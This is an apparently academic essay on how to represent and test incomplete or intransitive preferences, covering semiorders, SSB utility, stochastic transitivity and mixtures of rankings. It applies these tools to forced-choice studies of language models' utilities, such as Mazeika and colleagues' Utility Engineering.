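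A more flexible model, the interval order, lets the threshold vary between options. Each option has an interval of scores, and x beats y only when the whole of x's interval lies above the whole of y's. A very wide interval for the city week would explain why Ana can't rank it against three versions of the walking week. We can rule this out by improving both holidays. Suppose Ana prefers each improved holiday to its original, so its interval lies above the original's. Whichever original interval has the higher top, its improved version lies above both originals. In an interval order, at least one improved holiday must therefore beat the other holiday in its original form. But when we add $20 to each in turn, Ana doesn't prefer the improved walking week to the plain city week, or the improved city week to the plain walking week, so thresholds attached to individual options can't explain her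 preferences.

If preferences form a semiorder, their ties help to reveal the order of the scores. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a method that ranks x at least as high as y when x does at least as well as y against every option. In the numerical example, A+ beats A, and B ties with both. B therefore does worse than A+ against A, and better than A against A+, so the method recovers the order A+, B, A. It would also place Ana's city week between the two walking weeks, although her preferences give it no such position, so the method recovers the order of the scores only if the preferences were based on scores.

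### Ties and gaps with the same strict preferences

Indifference can still be intransitive without thresholds. Suppose we count x as at least as good as y when at least one of an agent's utilities rates x at least as high as y, instead of requiring all of them to agree. This relation is always complete, since every utility rates one option at least as high as the other. The agent strictly prefers x to y only when every utility rates x strictly higher.

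This rule gives the same two strict preferences as unanimity when applied to Ana's two utilities, for W+ over W and for L over B. The eight pairs that were gaps become ties. She is now indifferent between W and C and between C and W+, but prefers W+ to W. The two rules can give different strict preferences only where some utility rates two options equally, and neither of Ana's does. Her strict preferences therefore can't show whether she has gaps or intransitive ties. Eliaz and Ok's criterion classifies the eight pairs as indecision, but only because of how it defines indifference.

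The same two rules arise for beliefs. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts Bewley's unanimity rule with "justifiable" preferences, which need the support of only one probability distribution. Betting on rain and not betting are unranked for Ana under Bewley's rule and tied under the justifiable one. Paying her a dollar not to bet changes neither result.

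*Preference Structures* describes an agent with two preference relations. The core relation contains the comparisons the agent is sure of, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The revealed relation contains the agent's choices from every pair, and is complete but may be intransitive. Choices must respect the core, so if the agent chooses x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, it must be willing to choose x over z. Nishimura and Ok prove that every such pair of relations comes from a single collection of rankings, which may be incomplete. The core contains the comparisons on which all the rankings agree, and the revealed relation contains those that at least one ranking supports.

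This framework allows an agent that is sure of nothing to make any pattern of forced choices, including a cycle. A cycle in a language model's answers could therefore come from picks between outcomes it doesn't rank. But if an agent follows a consultant's advice on all its hard pairs, and the consultant's complete ranking agrees with the agent's core, then the agent's strict choices are transitive and can't form a cycle.

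### Cycles from comparing attributes

Amos Tversky's additive-difference model, from 1969, shows how a systematic method of comparison can produce strict cycles. The agent compares two options attribute by attribute, transforms each difference and adds up the results:

x ≽ y exactly when Σᵢ fᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ rates the options on attribute i. Each fᵢ is increasing, and fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d) for any difference d. If every fᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum is the difference between the two options' weighted totals, and those totals are an ordinary utility function. Cycles become possible when large differences count for more than their proportional share. Suppose Ana rates three holidays as follows.

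| Holiday | Weather | Food | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| City | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Beach | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each row adds up to 6, so unweighted totals would make all three equal. If f squares each difference and keeps its sign, the mountains beat the city. They lose by 1 on weather and on food but win by 2 on scenery, which gives −1 − 1 + 4 = 2. The city beats the beach by the same margin because of its food, and the beach beats the mountains because of its weather. If f took square roots instead, a difference of 2 would count for less than two differences of 1, and the cycle would run the other way.

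If the columns are three equally likely states of the world, the same calculation is an example of regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In this theory, an agent compares what two gambles would pay in each state, transforms the differences in utility and weights the results by probability.

The additive-difference model can still predict choices that were not used to fit it. For example, it predicts that a new holiday rated 3, 3 and 2 would be chosen over each of the other three. It also never predicts that someone will choose an option that is worse on one attribute and no better on any other. But it requires ratings on separate attributes, which a list of choices between outcomes doesn't provide.

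### A number for each pair

Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, introduced in 1982, needs no attributes. It replaces the score of an option with a number φ(x, y) for each pair, where φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). A positive number means that the agent prefers x to y. For lotteries p and q, we average over the pairs of outcomes they could produce:

p ≻ q exactly when φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0.

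If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, this is ordinary expected utility. The simplest example with no such u is a rock-paper-scissors matrix, where each entry is the value of φ for the row against the column.

| | Mountains | City | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| City | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beach | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every holiday loses to another, but a lottery that gives each holiday a one-third chance has φ = 0 against every holiday, and therefore against every lottery over them. An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite list of outcomes. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, explain that this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, as Fishburn had noted. Suppose the first player picks x, the second picks y, and the second pays the first φ(x, y). Neither has an advantage, so the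 value of the game is zero. By the theorem, some lottery guarantees the first player at least zero on average, whatever the second player does, so no lottery beats it.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example with unequal margins. A hundred delegates vote on four budgets, and φ(x, y) is the number who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A beats B by 40, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The unbeaten lottery puts probability 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C. Against A, for example, it loses by 40 with probability 1/6 and wins by 10 with probability 2/3, so its average margin is zero. The fourth budget, D, receives no weight because it loses heavily to A and C, though it narrowly beats B.

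Every delegate has a transitive ranking, and only the majority preference is cyclic. Likewise, let φ(x, y) be the chance of choosing x over y minus the chance of choosing y over x. The earlier mixture of three holiday rankings then gives the rock-paper-scissors matrix with every entry divided by three.

SSB utility gives up independence as well as transitivity. The agent in the rock-paper-scissors example prefers the mountains to the city. But it prefers a 50–50 lottery between the city and the beach to a 50–50 lottery between the mountains and the beach, because φ of the mountain lottery against the city lottery is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −1/4. An SSB agent that satisfied independence would be an expected-utility maximiser.

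A lottery can also be unbeaten without beating any alternative. The equal lottery over three holidays ties with every alternative, including a guaranteed beach holiday. Such broad indifference can cause problems when agents share goods. Becker and colleagues give an example with three agents and three objects in which no random assignment is both efficient and free of envy.

### Dropping completeness and transitivity together

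Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, assume neither completeness nor transitivity. They prove that every reflexive relation on a metric space has a representation by a collection of sets of continuous utility functions. If the relation is also continuous and the space compact, the collection and its sets can be compact too. The formula is

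x ≽ y exactly when sup_U inf_{u in U} [u(x) − u(y)] ≥ 0,

where U ranges over the sets in the collection. On a finite list with finitely many functions, this means that x is at least as good as y when the functions in at least one set all agree that it is.

For example, the three rankings in the holiday mixture are mountains, city, beach; city, beach, mountains; and beach, mountains, city. Each pair of rankings forms a set. The first and third rankings agree only that the mountains are better than the city, the first and second only that the city is better than the beach, and the second and third only that the beach is better than the mountains. Together, the three sets represent the cycle.

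The same idea works for any finite pattern of preferences. For each pair with x ≽ y, we add a set of two rankings. One puts x first, y second and the remaining options below them. The other puts the remaining options first, in reverse order, then x and then y. The two rankings agree only that x is above y. Since we can do this separately for every comparison, no pattern of answers about pairs can refute the claim that some collection of sets represents an agent. Estevan and colleagues object that the representation requires a lot of information, and propose utility functions defined on only some of the options.

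Lotteries again make a stronger theorem possible. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, keep independence, in a version that also requires the converse. For lotteries over a separable metric space of outcomes, a reflexive relation satisfies this axiom if and only if there is a collection of nonempty convex sets of bounded continuous utility functions such that

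p ≽ q exactly when every set U contains some u with E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u).

They call the sets coalitions. A coalition blocks the judgment that p is at least as good as q if q has the higher expected utility under every member of the coalition. When every coalition has one member, the rule requires unanimity. Leonetti proves a version for lotteries with finitely many prizes. It holds for any set of outcomes, including the uncountable sets for which his theorem about unanimous utilities fails.

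In the 2015 working version of the paper, Hara and colleagues show that preferences are complete if and only if the coalitions can be chosen so that any two share a member. The pairs of holiday rankings meet this condition if each ranking assigns utilities 2, 1 and 0 and each coalition also includes all the averages of its two utilities. No utility belongs to all three coalitions, so the cycle is still possible. For complete and continuous preferences over a compact set of outcomes, they prove that there are no strict cycles if and only if some representation has a utility that belongs to every coalition. Quasi-transitive preferences need only one coalition, which gives the rule that one supporting utility is enough.

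If all the coalitions share a utility, the outcome that this utility rates highest is a best option. No coalition can block it, because every coalition contains that utility, which never rates another lottery higher. But if an agent that satisfies independence has a strict cycle over the three holidays, every lottery over them is beaten by another. Taking any holiday with positive probability and moving that probability to the holiday that beats it produces a better lottery. SSB agents avoid this only because they violate independence.

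Even without strict cycles, an agent's choices may disagree with the prices it sets. Hara and colleagues construct an agent that prefers a likely small prize to an unlikely large one, but has a lower minimum selling price for the gamble it prefers. Psychologists have found this pattern, called preference reversal, in people, and quasi-transitive preferences can't produce it.

### What each representation gives up

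| Representation | One score per option? | An unbeaten option on every finite menu? | Predictions for new pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiorder | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the scores |
| Additive differences | No | No | Yes, from attribute ratings |
| SSB utility | No | Only if lotteries are allowed | Only between lotteries |
| Sets of sets of utilities | No | No | No |
| Coalitional expected utility | No | Only without strict cycles | Only between some lotteries |

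The predictions in the last column assume that earlier choices have fixed the scores, ratings or other numbers. For 500 outcomes, a single utility has 500 scores, while an unrestricted SSB matrix has 124,750 entries, one for each pair. No entry can be worked out from the others, so an SSB model can predict choices between new pairs of sure outcomes only if something restricts the matrix. One way to restrict it is to describe each option by a short list of numbers and calculate φ from the two lists, as some reward models do. The model can then predict new comparisons while still allowing cycles.

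## What choice frequencies can and cannot reveal about the preferences behind them

If a language model is forced to choose repeatedly between two outcomes and picks each half the time, it may be indifferent between them, have a preferential gap, or answer from several rankings that disagree. Repeating the question, however many times, would not show which explanation is right.

Consistent answers don't show that a model's preferences are complete either. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness, meaning how consistently it picks the same option in a pair, as a proxy for completeness. But an agent with incomplete preferences is perfectly decisive if it uses a fixed rule to choose between options it can't rank. An agent can also have complete preferences and not be decisive at all, if it is indifferent between all the options.

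We can learn more from choice frequencies when we compare several pairs of options, because each hypothesis limits which combinations of frequencies are possible. Let p(A,B) be the probability that the agent chooses A over B in a forced choice.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity is the counterpart of transitivity for choice frequencies, and it has three common forms. Suppose an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The weak form requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. The moderate form requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes the less frequent of the first two choices, and the strong form at least as often as the more frequent one. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the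 time. It must then choose A over C at least 50% of the time under the weak form, 60% under the moderate form and 80% under the strong form.

A single utility with identical, independent noise implies the strong form of stochastic transitivity. The agent chooses x over y when u(x) + εₓ > u(y) + εᵧ, that is, when εᵧ − εₓ < u(x) − u(y). The noise difference has the same distribution for every pair and is symmetric around zero, so p(x,y) = F(u(x) − u(y)), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either, and p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C). The Bradley–Terry model is the case in which F is the logistic function.

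People often violate the strong form. In a 1969 experiment described by He and Natenzon, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. A third was slightly larger. The inmates chose it over the rectangle with a similar shape 85% of the time, but over the one with a different shape only 67% of the time, and the strong form requires at least 85%. Female túngara frogs violate it too. In tests with the calls of three males, A, B and C, they chose B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%.

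The rectangles show that a failure of the strong form is no evidence of incompleteness. Areas have a complete ranking, so every question about two unequal rectangles had a correct answer. The strong form failed because some pairs were harder to compare than others.

### One utility with unequal noise

The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to language models gives each outcome its own variance, so its noise is independent but not identical. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

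p(A,B) = Φ(0.5 / √9.01) ≈ 0.57

p(B,C) = Φ(0.5 / √0.02) ≈ 0.9998

p(A,C) = Φ(1 / √9.01) ≈ 0.63

The strong form would require p(A,C) to be at least 0.9998. It fails because A's score varies so widely that a lead of 0.5 or 1 has little effect on how often A is chosen, while the scores of B and C hardly vary. Each option still has one mean utility, and the agent chooses the option with the higher mean more often than not. A violation of the strong form therefore doesn't refute every single-utility model.

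Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the strong form of stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires independent and identically distributed noise, but Thurstonian models with unequal variances can violate the strong form. Their test on language models can therefore reject the Bradley–Terry model without rejecting the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which allows unequal variances.

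Thurstonian models do have to satisfy the moderate form, as the example does, since 0.63 is greater than 0.57. He and Natenzon show this for a whole class of models in which the choice probability depends on

(u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y),

where d measures how hard the two options are to compare and behaves like a distance, so that d(A,C) is never more than d(A,B) + d(B,C). In a Thurstonian model, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. Suppose the ratio is at least r for A against B and for B against C. Then u(A) − u(C) is at least r times d(A,B) + d(B,C), and so at least r times d(A,C). The ratio for A against C is therefore at least r too. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any choice probabilities satisfying the moderate form fit a model in this class. (Their version of the moderate form also excludes certain exact ties, which no finite amount of data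 could detect.)

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that pairwise data permit meaningful estimates of the choice probabilities if we assume strong stochastic transitivity, but not if we assume only the moderate or weak form. Researchers who give up the strong form therefore need another assumption, such as normally distributed scores, to predict choices for pairs they have not asked about.

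### Noise is also a mixture of orderings

Economists use "random utility model" more broadly than Chawla and colleagues do. Following Block and Marschak (1959) and Falmagne (1978), He and Natenzon define it as any probability distribution over strict rankings of the options, so a mixture of orderings is a random utility model by definition. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

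The Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models belong to the same class, because drawing a score for each option also ranks the options, so a distribution over scores gives a distribution over rankings. In the example with unequal noise, A's score is usually well above or well below B's and C's. The ranking is A, B, C about 57% of the time, B, C, A about 37% of the time, and B, A, C in nearly all the remaining cases. We could describe this agent as having one utility function with a very noisy score for A, or as having two main rankings and a rare third, and both descriptions give the same choice frequencies.

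The two hypotheses are therefore compatible. A single-utility model with independent noise is a special kind of mixture. The useful question is whether explaining a language model's answers requires a more general mixture.

An example from Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how the more general kind can explain a failure of the strong form. In an experiment on snacks, the subjects as a group chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Si reproduces these figures with four fixed rankings:

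| Ranking, best first | Share |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit | 58% |
| KitKat, fruit, M&M's | 3% |
| Fruit, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |

For example, the first three rows put KitKats above M&M's, and their shares add up to 84%. These are shares of people, but the sums would be the same for one language model that drew its answers from these rankings in these proportions. The figures also satisfy the moderate form, so one utility could explain them if KitKats were harder to compare with fruit snacks than with M&M's. Si finds that differences between people fit the data from this experiment, and from one on judging images, better than differences in how hard the options are to compare.

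### The triangle inequality

Mixtures of orderings do have to satisfy a condition of their own. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. So a ranking that puts C above A must either put B above A or put C above B. The probability of the first event can't exceed the sum of the other two, and rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an adviser who meets her student three times a week in the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always chooses whichever of the two places on offer is nearer to her last class. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. As in the earlier mixture of three holiday rankings, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A,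 each two times in three. This majority cycle violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The triangle inequality just holds, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum it allows.

A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These figures satisfy the weak form, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1 and a mixture can't exceed 1. An adviser who always chose by distance would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Si makes the same point with 90%, 90% and 60%, and notes that a person with one complete ranking could still choose this way if A and C were especially hard to compare.

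The inequality also limits how often choices can follow a cycle. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with equal probability, that probability can be at most two thirds under a mixture of transitive rankings. An agent with a definite cyclic preference that made a mistake one time in ten would follow its cycle 90% of the time, far above the limit. If it made a mistake more than one time in three, however, its choice frequencies would fit a mixture.

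With up to five options, pairwise choice frequencies fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1. Moderate stochastic transitivity implies this inequality, because if p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), then the left-hand side is at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1. So with up to five options, a mixture of rankings can reproduce any pairwise choice frequencies that He and Natenzon's models can.

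### What the tests find in people

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences. He screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that six of the eight had choice frequencies that violated some triangle inequality, but only one person's violation was statistically significant.

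They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of five gambles, which gave 54 sets of results. Two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, about as many as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. But both came from the same student, who may really have departed from the model. The test was fairly sensitive. In simulations of 1,000 alternatives that no mixture could produce, it rejected the mixture about 77% of the time.

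Counting cycles would have given different results. Regenwetter and colleagues combined each student's first answers about every pair into one pattern, the second answers into another, and so on, then counted the cycles in all 20 patterns. The two significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles, but some results that fitted the mixture perfectly had more than 29. Testing whether cycles occur more often than they would by chance doesn't help either. As *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) points out, nearly every pattern of coin tosses contains a cycle if the list of options is long. An agent could therefore have cycles in nearly all its patterns and still pass this test.

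Passing the triangle test shows only that some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the frequencies. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that the test treats each pair separately and ignores which answers occur together. An agent could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and have the reverse cycle on the other days. All its choice frequencies would be 50%, so it would pass, although its preferences would never be transitive. Its three answers from any one day would always form a cycle. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle on a quarter of days, and an agent with a transitive ranking each day would never produce one.

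This comparison is hard to make with language models. When researchers ask each question in a separate prompt, the model's input doesn't include its other answers. The answers are therefore independent, as Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes, but researchers can't tell which ones came from the same ranking. If researchers put all the questions in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the model's input, and later answers may change to agree with them.

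Consistency within a set of answers also does not show that the answers are stable between sets. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that draws a new random ranking for each run and bases every comparison on it. Its answers are perfectly transitive within each run but completely unstable between runs. When they compared three language models on ranking people for housing help and emergency care, Llama was always the most consistent within runs, but Qwen was the most stable between them.

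### A case in which gaps and mixtures differ

An agent with preferential gaps must still pick somehow when it faces a forced choice, and its choice frequencies depend on how it picks. If Ana draws one of her utilities at random for each question, her answers form a mixture of orderings. If she always maximises the sum of her utilities, her answers follow a single ranking. If she tosses a coin for every pair she doesn't rank, she can produce frequencies that no mixture of orderings could produce.

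In the earlier example of holidays that offer sun, good food or museums, Ana ranks two holidays only when one offers everything the other does. Otherwise she tosses a coin, so she chooses sun alone over food with museums half the time, food alone over sun with museums half the time, and museums alone over sun with food half the time. The three probabilities add up to 1.5.

If Ana's choices came from a mixture of rankings, the frequencies with which she chose each attraction alone over the other two together could add up to no more than 1. She always chooses a holiday with two attractions over a holiday with only one of them, so every ranking in the mixture must do the same. No such ranking can put sun alone above food with museums and also food alone above sun with museums. The same holds for the other two pairs of comparisons, so a ranking can favour the single attraction in at most one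 of the three, which is why Ana needed at least three utilities.

Any three of these six holidays satisfy the triangle inequality, so that test is not enough for longer lists. He and Natenzon use six options with almost the same structure to show that one of their models need not be a mixture. The test on all six holidays still works if Ana makes a few mistakes. If she chose wrongly 1% of the time in each of the six pairs where she does rank a holiday with one attraction against a holiday with two, the limit would rise only from 1 to 1.06.

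Language models may sometimes toss coins in this way. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse difficult ethical choices, and may write that they are picking at random. The paper's statistical model allows for this by giving each ranking a fixed probability of a coin toss. That probability is the same for every pair, but preferential gaps would produce coin tosses only on particular pairs.

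### Improving one option, then the other

The small-improvement test gives a sharper prediction when the improvement is large enough for the agent to clearly favour it over the original. Suppose an agent chooses A and B equally often, and chooses A+, an improved version of A, over A 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores, so it predicts that the agent will also choose A+ over B 95% of the time. So does any other single-utility model with identical, independent noise. An agent with a preferential gap may still choose A+ over B only about half the time. Twenty answers are enough to tell 50% from 95%, compared with about 1,600 for the much smaller improvement considered earlier.

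Economists have known of this problem for the strong form since at least 1958, when Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described it. In a version attributed to L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the choice, although the child would immediately choose the bicycle with the bell over the one without. In an experiment cited by He and Natenzon, 21 Caltech students chose between a safer and a riskier lottery, adjusted so that each student chose them about equally often. The students chose a slightly better version of the safer lottery over the original 95% of the time, but over the riskier lottery only 78% of the time. That was more often than before the improvement, but much less often than a Bradley–Terry model predicts.

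A mixture of orderings is compatible with almost any result. If half the answers come from the ranking A+, A, B and half from B, A+, A, then A+ and A each beat B exactly half the time, even though A+ always beats A. If A+ instead beats A 95% of the time and A still beats B half the time, the triangle inequality requires only that A+ beat B at least 45% of the time.

Unequal noise can also keep the choice between A+ and B near 50%. Suppose A and B have the same mean utility, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and A+ and 3 for B. If A+ has a mean utility 0.233 higher than A, it is chosen over A 95% of the time but over B only 53% of the time.

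We can rule out this explanation by improving B as well, just as improving both holidays ruled out an interval order. Suppose B+ also beats B 95% of the time. Since A and B tie, A+ has the same average lead over both. If A is at least as noisy as B, A+'s lead over A varies at least as much as its lead over B, so A+ must beat B at least 95% of the time. If B is noisier, the same argument shows that B+ must beat A at least 95% of the time. So if A+ beats B and B+ beats A only about 50% of the time, no Thurstonian model with independent draws can fit, whatever its variances.

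Noise shared by A and A+ can still produce this result. Suppose every score has a standard deviation of 1, but the scores of A and A+ rise and fall together, so that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If A+ scores 0.1645 higher than A on average, it beats A 95% of the time. If B's score varies independently of both, A+ beats B only about 55% of the time, and B+ can likewise beat A only about 55% of the time. This might happen if Ana's enthusiasm for walking varied from day to day while her desire for an extra $20 stayed the same. Two descriptions of a walking week that differ only by $20 also share most of their words, so the wording could affect a language model's scores for both in the same way.

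Shared noise is itself a mixture of orderings, in which the two walking weeks often rank both above the city week or both below it. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish shared noise from several orderings without an explicit model of the correlations.

### Letting the agent decline

Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that experiments on transitivity avoid forced choices and let people say they are indifferent. If an agent may decline, p(A,B) and p(B,A) can add up to less than 1. The triangle inequality still holds for any mixture of transitive preferences, including incomplete ones, because whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A violation would then count against transitivity and could not be due to incompleteness.

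An indifferent agent should decline to choose between A and B but choose A+, a slightly improved version of A, over B. An agent with a gap may decline both times, and experimenters can improve A in steps to find the point at which it starts to choose. Declining doesn't prove that there is a gap, because the agent may have a complete ranking but find the comparison too hard, or a developer may have trained a language model to avoid the subject.

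The table assumes that A and B tie in forced choices, and that A+ beats A and B+ beats B 95% of the time. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, it also assumes that the agent picks either option with equal probability when it has to choose across a gap, and that neither improvement is large enough to make it prefer A+ to B or B+ to A.

| Hypothesis | Strong form | Triangle inequality | A+ against B, and B+ against A | If the agent may decline |
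|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility, equal independent noise | Holds | Holds | Both 95% | Declines only near ties |
| One utility, unequal independent noise | Can fail | Holds | At least one is 95% or more | Declines only near ties |
| Mixture of orderings, including shared noise | Can fail | Holds | Each 45% or more | Usually chooses, but its choice varies |
| Preferential gaps | Can fail | Holds, but a test on six options can fail | Both near 50% | Declines before and after the improvement |
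| One complete ranking, some pairs hard to compare | Can fail | Can fail | Both above 50% | May decline hard pairs |
| Cyclic preferences | Fails | Fails if every link in a cycle exceeds two thirds | No prediction | Usually chooses, and repeats the cycle |

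## Forced-choice experiments that fit a single utility

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., February 2025) remains the main evidence that one utility function describes a language model's choices. It covers 23 models released in 2023 and 2024, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several generations of Llama and Qwen. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer models, mostly with similar results.

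### Fitting 1,000 numbers to 8,965 pairs

For each model, the procedure first pairs every outcome with two others picked at random and fits rough utilities to the model's choices. It then adds pairs in batches of up to 500, mostly rarely compared outcomes with similar estimated utilities, and refits the utilities after each batch. It stops at 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs. The model judges each pair ten times in each order, giving about 179,000 answers. The procedure uses these to fit 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes.

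The researchers then test the utilities on randomly selected pairs left out of the fit. They reduce the 20 answers for each pair to a single winner and count how often the fitted utilities predict it. A pair that splits 11 to 9 therefore counts as much as one that splits 20 to 0. This accuracy tests the order of the scores but barely tests the Thurstonian formula for the frequencies.

Mazeika and colleagues compare three measures with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The first, average confidence, is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over all pairs. The second is the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle, and the third is accuracy on held-out pairs.

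| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 (using its logarithm) |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

Random answers score above 50% on confidence because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The reported rate of cycles falls below 1% in the largest models, though GPT-4o's is higher. On all three measures, models with more knowledge behave more like agents with a single utility.

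### Lotteries, activations and free answers

The researchers also fitted utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The difference tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election.

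The fitting procedure does not guarantee that a model will value each gamble at the average of its outcomes. The Thurstonian scale depends on how often a model's answers vary, and a model could rank sure outcomes consistently but value gambles in some other way. But this result is not evidence that the model's preferences are complete, because an agent with several utilities would produce it too if it settled every hard choice by maximising their sum.

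In 20 short scenarios, the larger models also tended to value a situation for what it was likely to lead to. In one scenario, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out if he works hard, but only a 20% chance of promotion if he doesn't work for it. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of these numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices hardly better than chance. In the largest models, it was nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. In a follow-up, *AI Wellbeing* (2026),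 Ren and colleagues fitted utilities to what they call a model's experiences. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, their probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, against 84.6% for the fitted utilities.

The probes partly address an earlier worry, that a logit belongs to a letter in one particular prompt and may not reflect anything general about the outcome. Here the activations contain information that predicts choices even though no rival outcome is present. But the probe produces only one number per outcome. If the activations contained two conflicting utilities, each readable as a weighted sum, their total would also be a weighted sum, and the probe could recover it.

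Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so 36.6% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, 60% is far better than chance. The score counts every other answer as a failure, whether the model chose a painting with almost the highest utility or picked arbitrarily among paintings it doesn't rank.

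### What average confidence says about completeness

Mazeika and colleagues recognise that an agent may have preferential gaps, but forced choices can't reveal them. They use average confidence as a proxy for completeness and interpret its rise as "a form of emerging completeness", though they concede that the preferences may be either coherent or "merely random arrangements".

Even as a rough guide, the proxy allows for many gaps. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% could reflect unanimous answers for 81% of pairs and evenly split answers for the other 19%. Some or all of those splits could come from gaps.

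Held-out accuracy has the same weakness. If a model's choices are perfectly predictable for 84% of pairs and arbitrary for the other 16%, the fitted utilities should predict all of the first group and half of the second, for an accuracy of 92%. Accuracy can be higher still if the model uses a fixed rule to choose between options where it has no preference, such as maximising the sum of its utilities.

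An agent with many gaps in its preferences could produce results close to all three of GPT-4o's. Suppose an agent has two utilities, each with a bell-shaped distribution over the outcomes, with a correlation of 0.87 between them. Two such utilities with correlation r disagree on a share 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π of pairs, here about 16%. Suppose also that the agent chooses consistently when its utilities agree and tosses a coin for each answer when they don't. The sum of the two utilities would then predict about 92% of its choices, and its average confidence would be about 93%.

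Cycles would also be rare. Three options can form a cycle only if at least two of their three pairs are unranked, which is true of about 7% of triads. In those triads, the coin tosses produce a cycle one time in four, so about 1.8% of all triads would be cyclic. (By the same count, purely random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triads, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' measure gives 33%, so the comparison with GPT-4o's 2.5% is only approximate.)

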